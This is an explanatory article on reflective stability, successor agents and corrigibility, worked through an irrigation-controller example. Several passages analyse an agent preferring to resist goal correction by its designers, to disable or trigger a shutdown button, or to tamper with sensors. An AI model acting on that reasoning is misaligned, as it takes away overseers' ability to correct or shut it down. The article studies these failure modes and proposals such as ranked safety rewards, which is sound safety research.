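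It has two axioms. A lottery is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, and a scenario is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each available action.

1. Consequentialism: the list of lotteries alone determines how the agent chooses. The choice may be foolish. An agent that always takes the first action on the list satisfies this axiom.
2. Reflective stability: a retiring leader must choose a successor, who will then face a scenario drawn at random. If some candidate would produce the same results as the leader in every scenario, the leader's choice must lead to the same overall lottery as appointing that candidate.

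Suppose, as an example, that the only outcomes are winning and losing. In scenario 1 the leader could have a 0.4 or a 0.6 chance of winning and takes 0.4. In scenario 2 it could have 0.5 or 0.3 and takes 0.5. In scenario 3 every action gives a 0.3 chance. The leader may face either of these choices of successor:

| Equally likely scenarios | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.4 and 0.5, average 0.45 (same as the leader) | 0.4 and 0.3, average 0.35 |
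| 1 and 3 | 0.6 and 0.3, average 0.45 | 0.4 and 0.3, average 0.35 (same as the leader) |

The leader sees the same list in both rows, 0.45 followed by 0.35, so consequentialism requires it to make the same choice in both. But stability requires it to appoint the first candidate in the top row and the second in the bottom row. A leader that chooses this way in scenarios 1 and 2 therefore cannot satisfy both axioms.

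In general, a stable leader cannot pass up a change to the lottery in one scenario and the opposite change in another. The post treats lotteries as points in space and shows that all the changes a stable leader passes up lie on a plane or on one side of it. The direction perpendicular to the plane gives each outcome a utility. A second set of utilities breaks any ties, then a third, until one lottery remains. The converse also holds, by the averaging argument.

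A fixed utility is therefore a conclusion, since the same direction has to apply in every scenario. But that conclusion depends heavily on the axioms. An agent whose goals changed with the date would break the first axiom, because its choices would depend on something besides the lotteries. A leader that hoped for a successor with better judgement about what to value might break the second by rejecting a candidate that behaved just like the leader.

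Updateless agents also violate the first axiom. In counterfactual mugging, such an agent gives up $10 when it could lose nothing, but it would keep its money if offered the same two results without Omega involved. The theorem therefore does not apply to the agents that Demski and colleagues study. It also assumes that the leader knows the lottery each candidate would produce, and that the choice of successor does not affect which scenario arises. The latter assumption excludes a predictor that reads the successor's code.

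A commenter on the post objected that the first axiom is trivial or false, depending on what counts as an outcome. If "I climbed the mountain and it was sunny" is an outcome, caring about the climb itself is consistent with the axiom. If outcomes are only what results from an action, someone who enjoys climbing for its own sake violates it. The author replied that outcomes are just labels, but that the proof requires that every action can lead to every outcome. This fails when an action is part of its own outcome, and the author accepted that caring about actions in this way breaks the theorem.

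The economist Peter Hammond published a related argument in 1988, in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*. He modelled a decision as a tree with branch points for the agent's choices, chance events with known probabilities, and uncertain states of the world.

### A parent that is unsure of its own goals

Uncertainty about what to value need not prevent tiling if the parent can express that uncertainty within U. Suppose the parent works for a farmer who probably cares about the crop, as U describes, but who with probability 0.2 cares only about water. If the farmer cares only about water, the utility is 10 for leaving the water off and 0 for irrigating. Before the controller acts, the farmer will send a message saying which of the two is true.

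The parent can treat the farmer's wishes as a node in the causal graph, with an arrow to utility. A controller that reads only the soil sensor leaves the water off 30 percent of the time, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.12. One that also reads the message has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.52. The message is one more observation, and Soares's proof applies unchanged.

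The result is different if U describes only the crop and the message makes the controller adopt another utility function. The controller's expected utility under U is then 0.8 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 3.8 = 8.28, less than the 9.4 it would have if it ignored the message. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a realistic agent of this kind will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns what to value. Line (9) fails because the utility function in the successor's proofs depends on the message. Line (10) would then add quantities on different scales, and the total would not be the parent's expected utility.

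The first approach requires the parent to start with the right uncertainty and a common scale for comparing crops with water. The Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, likewise shows that an AI system will accept being switched off if it is optimizing a person's utility but does not know what that utility is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that getting an AI system to optimize a person's utility at all is a difficult open problem.

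### Goals that depend on an outdated world model

U is also a variable in the parent's causal graph, and a more capable successor may replace that graph. Suppose U depends on a single soil variable in the parent's model, wet or dry, while the successor's model has separate variables for moisture at the surface and at the roots. When the surface is wet and the roots are dry, "wet soil" has no clear meaning, so the successor must decide how to restate U.

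Suppose the soil is wet at the surface but dry at the roots with probability 0.1, and the crop depends on its roots. A successor that goes by the surface then leaves the water off when it should irrigate. Each such case yields 2 instead of 10, so the average loss is 0.8, even if the successor reasons perfectly from its restated goal.

Here the proof fails at lines (7) and (8). The formula φ compares actions by the parent's U, but the successor proves a statement about different variables. Condition (4) establishes only that this statement is true. The parent would also have to prove that the translation preserves U's ranking of the actions, and it may not understand the new variables well enough to do so.

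Everitt and colleagues avoid this by defining utility on the history of actions and observations. A successor with the same sensors can apply such a function whatever its world model. But anyone who cares about the crop must then define its value in terms of sensor readings, which gives the agent more reason to tamper with the sensors.

### Designers who want to correct the goal later

Suppose the message comes from the controller's designers, who have a 20 percent chance of deciding that saving water was the right goal all along. The arithmetic is the same: by U, a controller that accepts the correction is worth 8.28 and one that prevents it is worth 9.4, so a realistic parent would give up as much as 1.12 in utility to prevent it. The parent does not care that the designers may be right, because it judges the change by U, the goal they want to replace.

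If the designers rewrite the controller directly, condition (5) fails because A′ no longer follows π′. Condition (13) covers this case, but it treats the correction as a failed installation and evaluates the result by U. If the designers send an instruction instead, the controller's fallback policy could be to obey it. But in dry weather the controller would soon prove that, by U, irrigating is better than obeying an order to save water. Soares's parent may still build an obedient controller if it can prove that 8.28 is at least the value of its own fallback, but the theorem gives it no reason to prefer an obedient controller.

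AI designers therefore have reasons to both want and fear stable goals. Demski and colleagues want assurance that a highly intelligent system will not be motivated to remove its safeguards, either by modifying itself or by manipulating people. The hedonistic chess player shows what can happen without stable goals. But Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct a badly specified u_1, and that preventing self-modification helps little if the original utility function was bad.

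In 2015, Soares and three co-authors called an agent "corrigible" if it accepts correction. Such an agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the button press, ensure that any agents it creates are also corrigible, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. The requirement about new agents is a tiling requirement. They also included a tendency to repair broken safety measures. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers a narrower problem and drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage a shutdown request.

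A simple reward for shutting down does not solve the problem. If shutdown is worth 0 to the controller and carrying on is worth 9.4, the controller has a reason to disable the button. If the designers raise the value of shutdown to 12, the controller has a reason to get the button pressed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward function can meet all five criteria across a broad class of decision problems if the agent maximizes that function's discounted sum. It proposes several rewards ranked by priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards.

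An agent with ranked rewards can still be reflectively stable in the forum post's sense, because the post allows a second set of utilities to break ties in the first. Soares's theorem would need changes, since its target theorem compares a single expected utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* instead describes how to modify any given goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. The basic method meets every requirement on the 2015 list except the one about new agents, which requires an extension.
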